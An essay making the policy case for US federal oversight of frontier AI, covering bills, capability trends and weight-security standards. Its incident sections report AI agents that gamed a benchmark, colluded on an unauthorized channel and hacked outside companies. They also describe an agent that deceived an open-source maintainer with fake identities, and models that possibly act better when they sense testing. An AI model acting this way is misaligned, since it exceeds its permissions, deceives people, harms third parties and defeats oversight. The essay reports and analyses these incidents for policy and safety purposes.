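# The case for federal oversight of frontier AI that raises security requirements as capabilities grow

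## What frontier AI oversight means and where US law stands

Frontier AI oversight is government supervision of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. American advocates mostly want the federal government to set security and testing requirements for these companies that become stricter as the models become more capable. Congress has not enacted such a system, though members of both parties have drafted bills that contain parts of it. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organizations in asking Senate leaders for binding federal standards. Their request followed a summer in which AI systems broke into outside companies' computers during testing.

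### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Which models qualify changes every few months, and officials need something they can measure, so legislators use training compute as a proxy. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and the threshold is usually 10^26. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, traces this threshold through three state laws and a federal draft of June 2026.

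A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach that number. Few companies can afford a hundred thousand such chips, and even those would need about twelve days at full speed. In practice it would take longer, because chips rarely run that fast during training.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill, covers only a "foundation model", meaning one that is trained on broad data, produces general output and can adapt to many different tasks. A program that only forecasts the weather would not be covered, however much computing was used to build it. The bill's count of training computation also includes later training, such as fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs), so a company that improves an existing model cannot restart the count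 at zero.

Training produces model weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. The weights are most of what a developer gets for its spending. A trillion weights at two bytes each make a two-terabyte file, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copies the file and has enough chips can run the model without repeating the training.

Most leading American developers keep their models' weights private and give customers access only through their own servers, where staff can watch for abuse and close accounts. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Researchers and small firms can then study and adapt the models cheaply, but the developers cannot recall the copies, and a user with modest skill can remove the safeguards with further training.

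Internal use is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release, for instance to write code or run experiments. The FRONTIER Act defines "deploying" a model as making it available to an outside party for use, modification or copying, but doesn't count giving it to an outside tester. A rule that covered only deployment would miss a model that the company's own staff had been using for months. The bill would therefore require large developers to publish written rules on catastrophic risk, called a framework, that cover decisions about both internal use and release. ARI and its allies also want models examined before either step.

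### Three meanings of "security"

People who agree that AI needs more security may want quite different things. One is to protect the model itself from theft and sabotage. A foreign intelligence service, a criminal group or an employee might steal a copy of the weights. They might also sabotage the model by altering its weights or tampering with its training data, perhaps so that it behaves normally until it meets a hidden trigger. The defences are the same as for any high-security computer system, including giving few people access, vetting staff and tightly limiting how much data can leave the building.

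Security can also mean preventing misuse by customers, such as someone with an ordinary account asking for help with a weapon. Developers respond by training models to refuse, filtering requests and checking who their customers are. Such misuse is one route to what the FRONTIER Act calls a catastrophic risk, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The bill covers assistance with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons, but leaves out information that is already public in similar form, such as in a textbook.

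Oversight also includes containing what the model does by itself. Developers increasingly run models as agents, which take many steps toward a goal without a person approving each one, and an agent can do damage that no thief or customer intended. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, and evasion of human control. This concern stopped being hypothetical in the summer of 2026. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that their own AI tools had breached other companies' systems. Containment relies on isolated test environments, monitoring and a dependable way to shut the model down.

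Theft undoes the other protections, because a thief who has the weights can run the model without its monitoring and remove its refusals. But securing the weights does not stop a customer from misusing the model through ordinary access. The categories also overlap, since an agent with access to the company's computers is a kind of insider and could in principle copy or alter its own weights.

The distinction affects which rules would help. A government test shortly before release can catch a model that would give customers dangerous assistance, but it comes too late to prevent a theft in the week after training ends or an agent's escape from its test environment during internal use. The federal tests that Rozen described measure models' hacking abilities, which matter for misuse and containment, but they don't measure how well a company guards its weights.

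### The argument in five claims

The case for federal oversight that becomes stricter as AI capabilities grow depends on five claims, which later sections test.

1. Capabilities are growing fast. The relevant measures are how long a task models can complete without help, and how much they add to a person's ability to hack a network or build a weapon. If progress were slow, Congress could wait for harms to appear and legislate afterwards, as it has for many other technologies.

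2. Protection should rise with capability. A thief gains little from a weak model, and a weak model does little damage outside its controls, so a single fixed standard would either burden harmless models or leave dangerous ones exposed. This is partly a judgement of value, about how much certain cost to bear now against an uncertain disaster. It is also possible to accept the principle and distrust detailed law as the means. John Bailey, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, argues for mandatory transparency as the starting point, on the ground that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

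3. Protection is lagging. To establish a gap one needs two measurements: what attackers, customers and models can now do, and what developers' defences would stop. Public evidence on the defences is thin, partly because a company that describes them in detail helps the attacker. ARI and its allies complain that neither the public nor lawmakers have meaningful insight into whether companies keep their own security commitments. The complaint is fair, but it cuts both ways, since outsiders who cannot see the defences will also struggle to show that they are inadequate.

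4. Companies and states will not close the gap alone. A company pays for its own security while strangers bear much of the harm when it fails, and a company that slows down to be careful may lose ground to one that does not. The coalition welcomed the voluntary commitments that leading developers made in 2026, but objected that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to." States can bind companies by law, but they have no intelligence services to tell them who is trying to steal what. The claim would fail if state law, insurers or the companies' own fear of disaster brought protection up to the necessary level anyway.

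5. Federal rules can close the gap at an acceptable cost. Two things have to hold here: officials must be able to write and enforce rules that work, and the price in money, delay and government power must be worth paying. House Speaker Mike Johnson has put the worry about price most simply. Congress, Johnson told CNN, should "not smother American innovation", a remark that Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, set beside the new push for legislation.

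The policy a person should want depends on which part of the argument they reject. Someone who thinks security already keeps pace with capabilities should want at most a law that holds companies to current practice. Someone who trusts the states to regulate should oppose any federal bill that displaces state laws. People who accept everything except the claim that federal rules can work without unacceptable drawbacks are in the most uncomfortable position, because they still see a danger that needs a remedy. They might look to lawsuits, government help with companies' defences, or a halt in development.

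A reader can be moderately confident in each of the five claims and still doubt that all of them hold. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five are true would be about 33%. The claims are not independent, though. Fast growth in capabilities makes a lag in protection more likely, which raises that combined chance. But it also makes workable federal rules harder to write, which lowers it, because rules that take years to draft become outdated sooner.

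### The position in December 2026

No federal statute sets safety or security duties for developing frontier models, although general laws, such as those against fraud and computer intrusion, apply to AI companies. California, New York and Illinois have enacted their own frontier AI laws.

Federal testing of frontier models before release is voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models under agreements with companies. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI are among those that have agreed, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). CAISI also examines foreign models, including GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights in June 2026. The FRONTIER Act would make the Department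 of Commerce the main regulator.

CAISI's new official name is the title of its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The change follows a September 29 directive in which President Trump had federal agencies adopt "Super Intelligence" as their term for AI, according to The News International's *Trump's super intelligence rebrand* (2026). Documents from before the change use the older name, as do the sections below. The center is small. It receives $10 million a year and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

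A June 2026 executive order added another voluntary framework, under which developers may share models with the government before release. The administration completed the details in August but had still not published them in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In September, Trump also asked leading companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News reported in November that the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance.

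The rival proposals in Congress differ most sharply over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer take the opposite approach in their outline of a SAFE AI Act, which also has sponsors from both parties. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The act would include civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models, but its sponsors were still gathering advice on the full text in November.

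Senate negotiators also had a draft that would have created a duty of care for AI companies (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm), let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Two weeks later, the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have meanwhile pressed for a vote on their own bill, which would set up a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems.

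None of these proposals had become law by early December. The subject has stayed on the agenda, judging by the headline of Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), published on December 4. The FRONTIER Act went to House committees on July 23 and was still pending there in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress.

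## How fast capabilities are growing and what went wrong in 2026

Of the five claims behind the case for oversight, the claim that capabilities are growing fast has the most data. Much of it comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of task leading models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. On a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, the best public models could complete tasks that take skilled humans up to 27 hours.

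### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives the same tasks, most of them software work, to skilled people and to AI models. The average time of the people who succeed becomes the length of the task, so a four-hour task is one that takes a competent person four hours. Each model then attempts the whole collection, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. In its simplest form the curve is

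p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task in human time, and b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, and h is the model's time horizon.

A model with a 27-hour horizon may therefore spend only a fraction of that time on a task of that length. It fails at half of such tasks, so no one can rely on it for them. It succeeds four times out of five only on shorter tasks. If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, or a little under seven hours.

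METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers models from 2019 onward. METR published its first estimates in March 2025, when the best horizon was about an hour. A rise from one hour to 27 hours in twenty months is 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. This is only a rough check, because METR changed the tasks in between, but it is about right. The pace used to be slower, and METR originally estimated a doubling every seven months, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on an update from earlier in 2026.

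METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimate of any single model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis without treating the human times as exact, since some tasks had few human attempts and some had no successful ones. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same error applied to the latest figure of 27 hours, the true horizon could be 12 or 62 hours. Even an error that large equals only a little over four months of growth at the current pace. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR happened to recruit stronger people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than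 they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for this.

### What a doubling every 3.6 months implies

If the pace holds, horizons will double every 3.6 months, growing by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) after t months. Twelve months contain 3.33 doublings, which is about a tenfold increase. The last column uses METR's original estimate of a seven-month doubling time for comparison.

| Months ahead | Growth, doubling every 3.6 months | A 27-hour horizon becomes | Growth, doubling every 7 months |
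|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 times | 33 hours | 1.1 times |
| 6 | 3.2 times | 86 hours | 1.8 times |
| 12 | 10 times | 270 hours | 3.3 times |
| 24 | 100 times | 2,700 hours | 11 times |

At forty hours a week, 2,700 hours is well over a year of one person's work. That figure is an extrapolation rather than a forecast, and nobody has measured anything like it. The slower column may be more useful to a legislator. Even if progress fell back to its old pace tomorrow, an agency that took two years to turn a new law into final rules would finish when horizons were eleven times as long as when Congress voted. The argument for requirements that adjust as models improve therefore doesn't depend on the fastest estimate being right.

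### Why danger does not rise in proportion

A model with ten times the time horizon is not ten times as dangerous, partly because a tenfold increase in the time a task takes a human does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for the models. The early growth from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier to achieve than growth from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

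The tasks also favor what models are good at. Developers improve models largely through reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI, a research group, found faster progress on three measures concentrated in those two fields, and warned that the faster pace may not extend to work that is harder to check. METR has started to test such work. When it asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so models lag on such work but may not have reached a limit.

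The size of the lag in practice is disputed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based projections with data OpenAI and Google have published on their internal AI use. One projection put the frontier time horizon at 26.7 hours in September 2026, at 80% reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which would make the internal horizons about twelve and nine minutes. The projection came from a separate benchmark index rather than METR's direct measurements, and real workloads may include tasks that nobody could finish, an objection Naam addresses. Even so, a gap that wide is hard to explain away, and it should lower confidence that benchmark horizons describe ordinary office work.

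Computer intrusion resembles the benchmarks more than it resembles office work. An attack either gets in or it doesn't, so a model can check its own progress, and developers can train on the task. An attacker who fails half the time can often try again. A small gain in capability can also make a model much more dangerous. If an intrusion takes twenty steps, a model that reliably completes nineteen is only a nuisance, but improving by one step lets it break in. Biological weapons differ because they require materials and laboratory work that no software benchmark covers.

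### What could slow the trend

Cost is one limit on how fast capabilities can grow. While reinforcement learning accounts for a small part of a developer's spending on computing, the developer can expand it tenfold without raising the total bill much. Once it is a large part, expanding it further raises the total. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth of about tenfold a year would slow in 2026 or 2027. It had not slowed as of METR's November measurement, which showed a doubling every 3.6 months, still about tenfold a year.

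AI systems that do research still need chips to test their ideas, so experiments could become another bottleneck. METR looked for signs of this in a November assessment of Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up, and METR observed no bottleneck that would stop it. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) accepts the doubling but points out that a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later.

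Developers can also slow down on purpose. OpenAI paused part of its training in the summer of 2026, after the first of the incidents described below.

### Mythos Preview and the growth of hacking ability

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not make it generally available. The company gave access to "a limited group of critical industry partners" so that they could prepare for a model it described as "strikingly capable at computer security tasks", according to HEAL Security's *UK gov's Mythos AI tests help separate cybersecurity threat from hype*.

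Independent testing matters more than a developer's own claims, because the developer has commercial reasons to describe its product as formidable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined Mythos Preview and published its results within about a week. The model was not far ahead of its recent rivals on isolated security puzzles, but it showed a larger gain in simulated attacks with many connected steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. In May, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, the institute reported that Mythos had completed one of these simulated attacks in six of ten attempts and had become the first model to finish a simulated attack on an industrial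 control system.

These numbers could be too high or too low. A simulated network has no staff to notice an intruder and respond, and AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which can inflate scores. But models solved harder tasks when AISI let them use more computing power per attempt, so a capped test can understate what a well-funded attacker could achieve. Even so, the trend in AISI's tests is clear enough. The length of cyber task that models could complete without help was doubling every few months, and the doubling had sped up.

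Withholding the model delayed wider access to comparable abilities, though probably not for long. By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step simulations. The institute later found that two open-weight Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. If a similar lag applied to Mythos Preview, a comparable model would become available for anyone to download between August and November 2026. The lag is an average over past models and may not hold for an unusually strong one. Still, a company that restricts access protects against misuse by its own customers but can't control what its competitors release.

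### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a difficult test in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible for the break-in.

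Some of the agents found a way to leave messages for one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on this unauthorized message board and more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They assigned tasks to each other and, in some cases, sacrificed their own chance of success to gather information for the group.

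The agents were trying to get a passing grade on ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the answers, so they searched other companies' computers for clues about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the agents gained nothing from the campaign.

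The damage was real but limited. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents had run their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and gained credentials for internal systems. The agents then returned to OpenAI's network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. Some agents recognized that the attack was wrong and refused to join. Others had doubts but dropped them when another agent told them to go ahead.

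The timeline is damaging to OpenAI. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the security staff who responded did not know what that team had seen. They closed some of the gaps, and the tests resumed. On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed a break-in. OpenAI's alarm went off on July 19, and its staff did not connect the two events until the next day.

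OpenAI attributed the failure partly to training that had rewarded cheating and partly to existing safeguards it had not turned on. It monitored the written reasoning of many models during training and everyday internal coding, but not in these tests. The tests also lacked the instructions and controls used in its public products. In later experiments, adding the standard product setup cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, it had improved those monitors during the investigation with hindsight from the incident, so the estimate deserves some caution.

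The company called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that it "should never have occurred". It put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold and required monitoring when its more capable models use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI investigated with advice from outside firms, including the security company CrowdStrike. It separately invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems. They spent six days on site, took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, and read or processed about 1,300 transcripts, relying heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. Their investigation did not cover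 the May warnings, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the company's planned fixes. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions but admit they were also under pressure because they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators.

This was mainly a failure of containment, one of the three meanings of security, and involved no misuse by customers. It was also close to a failure to protect models against theft and sabotage, because agents with administrator access to a research cluster have got past defences that should stop an outside thief. OpenAI's summary mentions no theft of weights, though the company did quarantine the weights of the model responsible.

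### The UK institute's test of Claude Mythos 5

Less than two weeks after OpenAI's alarm, AISI discovered that agents in one of its own tests had been acting against real people. The test was a hacking exercise on simulated networks, which AISI ran 122 times using seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the exercise in 10 runs and took 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The number of attempts does not explain the gap, since Mythos 5 was used in 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 35. But most of the 17 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so they are poor evidence of how often the model behaves this way.

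In that effort, the agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several online identities to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The institute conceded that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

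AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so none of them had escaped. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability. Both were common practice. Some runs contained a mistake that made the task appear to have no legitimate solution, but agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. AISI had judged the internet access acceptable for weaker models and admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Its general security monitoring caught the activity on July 28, three days after it began, and staff shut down every run within an hour.

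AISI investigated its own incident with help from the two developers and planned an outside review by METR. At first it could not tell whether the agent had understood that its targets were real. In a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. This did not lower the attack rate, even though the model often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. Newer Claude models attacked less often but also remarked more often that they were being tested, so the improvement may partly reflect better behavior under observation. In AISI's simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than the company's earlier models.

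Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026). It had already found four incidents in its own records, all in tests built by the same outside partner. The staff had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic then used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access and found no other case as serious.

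Like the Hugging Face break-in, the British incident concerns containment. It also relates to misuse, because the filters that AISI turned off are meant to stop customers from hacking with the model and might have blocked some of what the agent did unprompted. The incident does not directly concern the theft of weights.

### Whether federal rules would have prevented either incident

A rule limited to public release would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during internal use. The framework that the FRONTIER Act requires would cover such use, but OpenAI would have written its own, and it would have helped only if OpenAI had promised to monitor internal tests as closely as its products. OpenAI had the monitors but did not think these tests needed them, so it might well have left that promise out of the framework.

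A more specific rule would have had a better chance, such as one that barred anyone from running a model above some level of hacking ability, with access to tools, unless a working monitor was watching and someone had authority to stop the run. OpenAI later imposed much the same requirement on itself, and if its estimate is right, staff would have had more than a day to act. A duty to report early signs of lost control might also have forced someone to take the May observations to senior staff, although such a duty works only when the people who see a warning recognize it as one.

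But someone would have had to write the rule before July 2026. AISI employs specialists in this field, and that month it was still relying on an assumption about internet access that it had made for weaker models. There is no strong reason to think that American officials drafting a regulation a year or two earlier would have foreseen the problem better. A fixed list of precautions would have gone out of date much as AISI's assumption did. This favors rules that require a result, such as proof that a test environment can contain the model, with a new check whenever capabilities rise.

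The law could do more after an incident. OpenAI chose its investigators, their dates and what they could publish. By their account it was generous, but another company could decline to be investigated. METR has since called for independent investigations that trace misbehavior to its origins in training and judge whether the developer's fixes would work. The Decoder reported that METR acknowledges a full inquiry could take weeks or months. Investigators with a legal right of access would not need an invitation, so they would have less reason to worry about whether the next company would invite them.

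American law could not have bound AISI, a British government institute, but it could require American developers to give models without their usual filters only to testers who can contain them. Such a rule would have applied to AISI's exercise and to the four tests in which Anthropic's partner left the internet connected. It would also matter for any plan to expand federal testing, because each additional test of hacking ability means running a powerful model with its protections off. CAISI, which has a small budget, would have to meet the same standard.

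## What it takes to keep a model from being stolen or sabotaged

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters while looking for clues about a test's scoring program. A foreign intelligence service with the same access would probably have looked for model weights. A company can change a stolen password, but it can't recover or disable stolen weights, because the thief can duplicate the file and run it without any connection to the company's servers.

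A stolen copy of a model is cheap to use. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the nonprofit research organization RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which the weights may reveal. RAND put the cost of running a leading model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), while training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. By RAND's count, at least one and arguably two of the most capable models of their time had already leaked irreversibly.

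A stolen copy also loses much of its protection. Filters and account monitoring stay on the developer's servers, and the thief can train away the model's refusals, as Thiergart (2025) warned in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers.

A saboteur would alter the model but leave it in place. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, gives the example of a foreign government that plants a backdoor (a hidden way to control or disable a system) for use in a war. The backdoor would not hurt the developer's profits in peacetime, so the developer might never notice it. Unlike theft, sabotage can in principle be reversed if the developer discovers it and still has a copy of the model it knows is clean. Thiergart worries about how long this would take. If AI systems are doing most of a company's research, losing a few months could put it permanently behind.

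### RAND's five security levels

RAND's team, led by Sella Nevo, interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff from AI companies. The team listed 38 ways to steal model weights, such as password guessing, bribery and armed break-ins. Experts then scored how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. The team generally assigned each defence to the lowest security level (SL) at which an attacker could plausibly use the method it blocks. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 should also have every defence in SL1 and SL2.

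| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, regular software updates, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few people with access to weights, an insider-threat program, sweeps for unauthorized devices |
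| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage for weights, hardware limits on outgoing data, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, protection equal to that for Top Secret material |

SL4 and SL5 differ mostly in how badly the attacker wants a particular model. A leading cyber power can carry out more than a hundred operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop. SL5 is meant to stop the handful that it gives the highest priority. A company at SL4 could therefore withstand most Chinese operations and still lose its weights to one that Beijing made a top priority.

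Going from SL3 to SL4 changes how a company builds its data centers, because it must defend against the eight of the 38 attack methods that are probably beyond criminals but within reach of states. At SL4 the company no longer trusts software alone at critical points. The number of independent layers of security, each of which should hold if the others fail, rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Extra effort in one area does not make up for neglect in another, since a forgotten copy of the weights on an ordinary server would bypass all eight layers.

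RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND described its lists of measures as guidance rather than a compliance regime. The definitions of the levels, which describe the attackers each level should keep out, are therefore more settled than the lists, particularly for the highest levels.

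The scale also covers only the theft of weights. Many of the same defences would hinder a saboteur, but a company could protect its weights well and still train a model on poisoned data. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes voluntary federal standards with three levels of protection against tampering, and matches the upper two to RAND's SL4 and SL5.

### What the draft SL5 standard requires

In 2024 RAND judged that no one could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project founded in March 2025, is trying to make it achievable, with about a hundred specialists from AI companies, government and the data center industry. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the task force's first draft, is designed to defend against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

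The draft's 43 controls come from ten families in NIST's catalogue of security controls. The families are access control, configuration management, identification and authentication, physical protection, program management, personnel security, acquisition, supply chain risk, communications protection, and system and information integrity. Communications protection has 11 controls and supply chain risk has nine, together nearly half the total.

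The developer would train and use its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. The weights would stay there in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, which would run only code the developer had tested and signed. Hardware would cap how much data could leave an enclave, even if an intruder controlled every program inside.

The draft does not specify the cap on outgoing data. If it were one megabyte per second, copying out a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days, which gives the staff time to notice. The same connection could carry the text of 5,000 AI agents that each write 200 characters a second. The method depends on the weights being far larger than the useful output, so it would be less effective for a small model or for one that sends out large amounts of video.

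Staff would fall into five tiers according to their access. Only top-tier staff could enter the most secure areas unescorted, and they would always have to go in pairs. The buildings would follow part of the federal rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, including shielding against stray radio signals and a ban on wireless devices.

Most of these take years to obtain, which is why the task force started with them. A developer can change a password policy in a week, but it cannot shield a finished data center or add security features to a chip already in production. Chip makers need the requirements while they are still designing the chip. Later versions will add the many other controls that a full SL5 standard would contain, taking most of them from existing high-security rules.

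The task force wants developers to be capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and able to activate it within six months of deciding to. Its engineers are already building mock SL5 data centers with frontier developers, according to MATS, a research training program.

The draft acknowledges several unsolved problems. Private companies lack the government's powers to investigate job applicants, so adequate vetting may require federal help or new legal authority. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may make it difficult to monitor staff closely. Nobody has a reliable way to detect training data poisoned by a sophisticated attacker. A company's own security chief would certify its buildings, and the task force asks whether that provides meaningful assurance. The draft also contains no measures specific to AI systems that act against their developer, although it says much of the protection against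 spies should work on them too. That omission looks more serious after the events of July 2026 than it did in March.

### Where the leading developers stand

The most recent evidence puts OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. It comes from a *Financial Times* report of December 4 that relied on two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) says the report placed both companies below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied the companies' security, told the newspaper that neither was fully at SL3.

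Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is reasonable because outsiders can't see most SL3 measures. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report.

Anthropic's own statements are better evidence. According to Faisal, the company's August 2026 risk report described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who combine previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. The report added that no frontier developer met that bar. A company has little to gain from understating its security, so this is good evidence that Anthropic has not reached SL4. It also fits a rating slightly below SL3, because RAND's definition of SL3 includes protection against insiders. Anthropic's claim about its competitors is weaker evidence.

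*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, gives a more favorable outside view, placing frontier developers broadly at SL3. It credits Anthropic with some measures closer to SL4, such as letting only approved programs run and limiting outgoing data, though Anthropic enforces that limit in the network and SL4 requires it in hardware. OpenAI has published less detail. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with some well behind. If both estimates are roughly right, the industry has gained at most one level since then.

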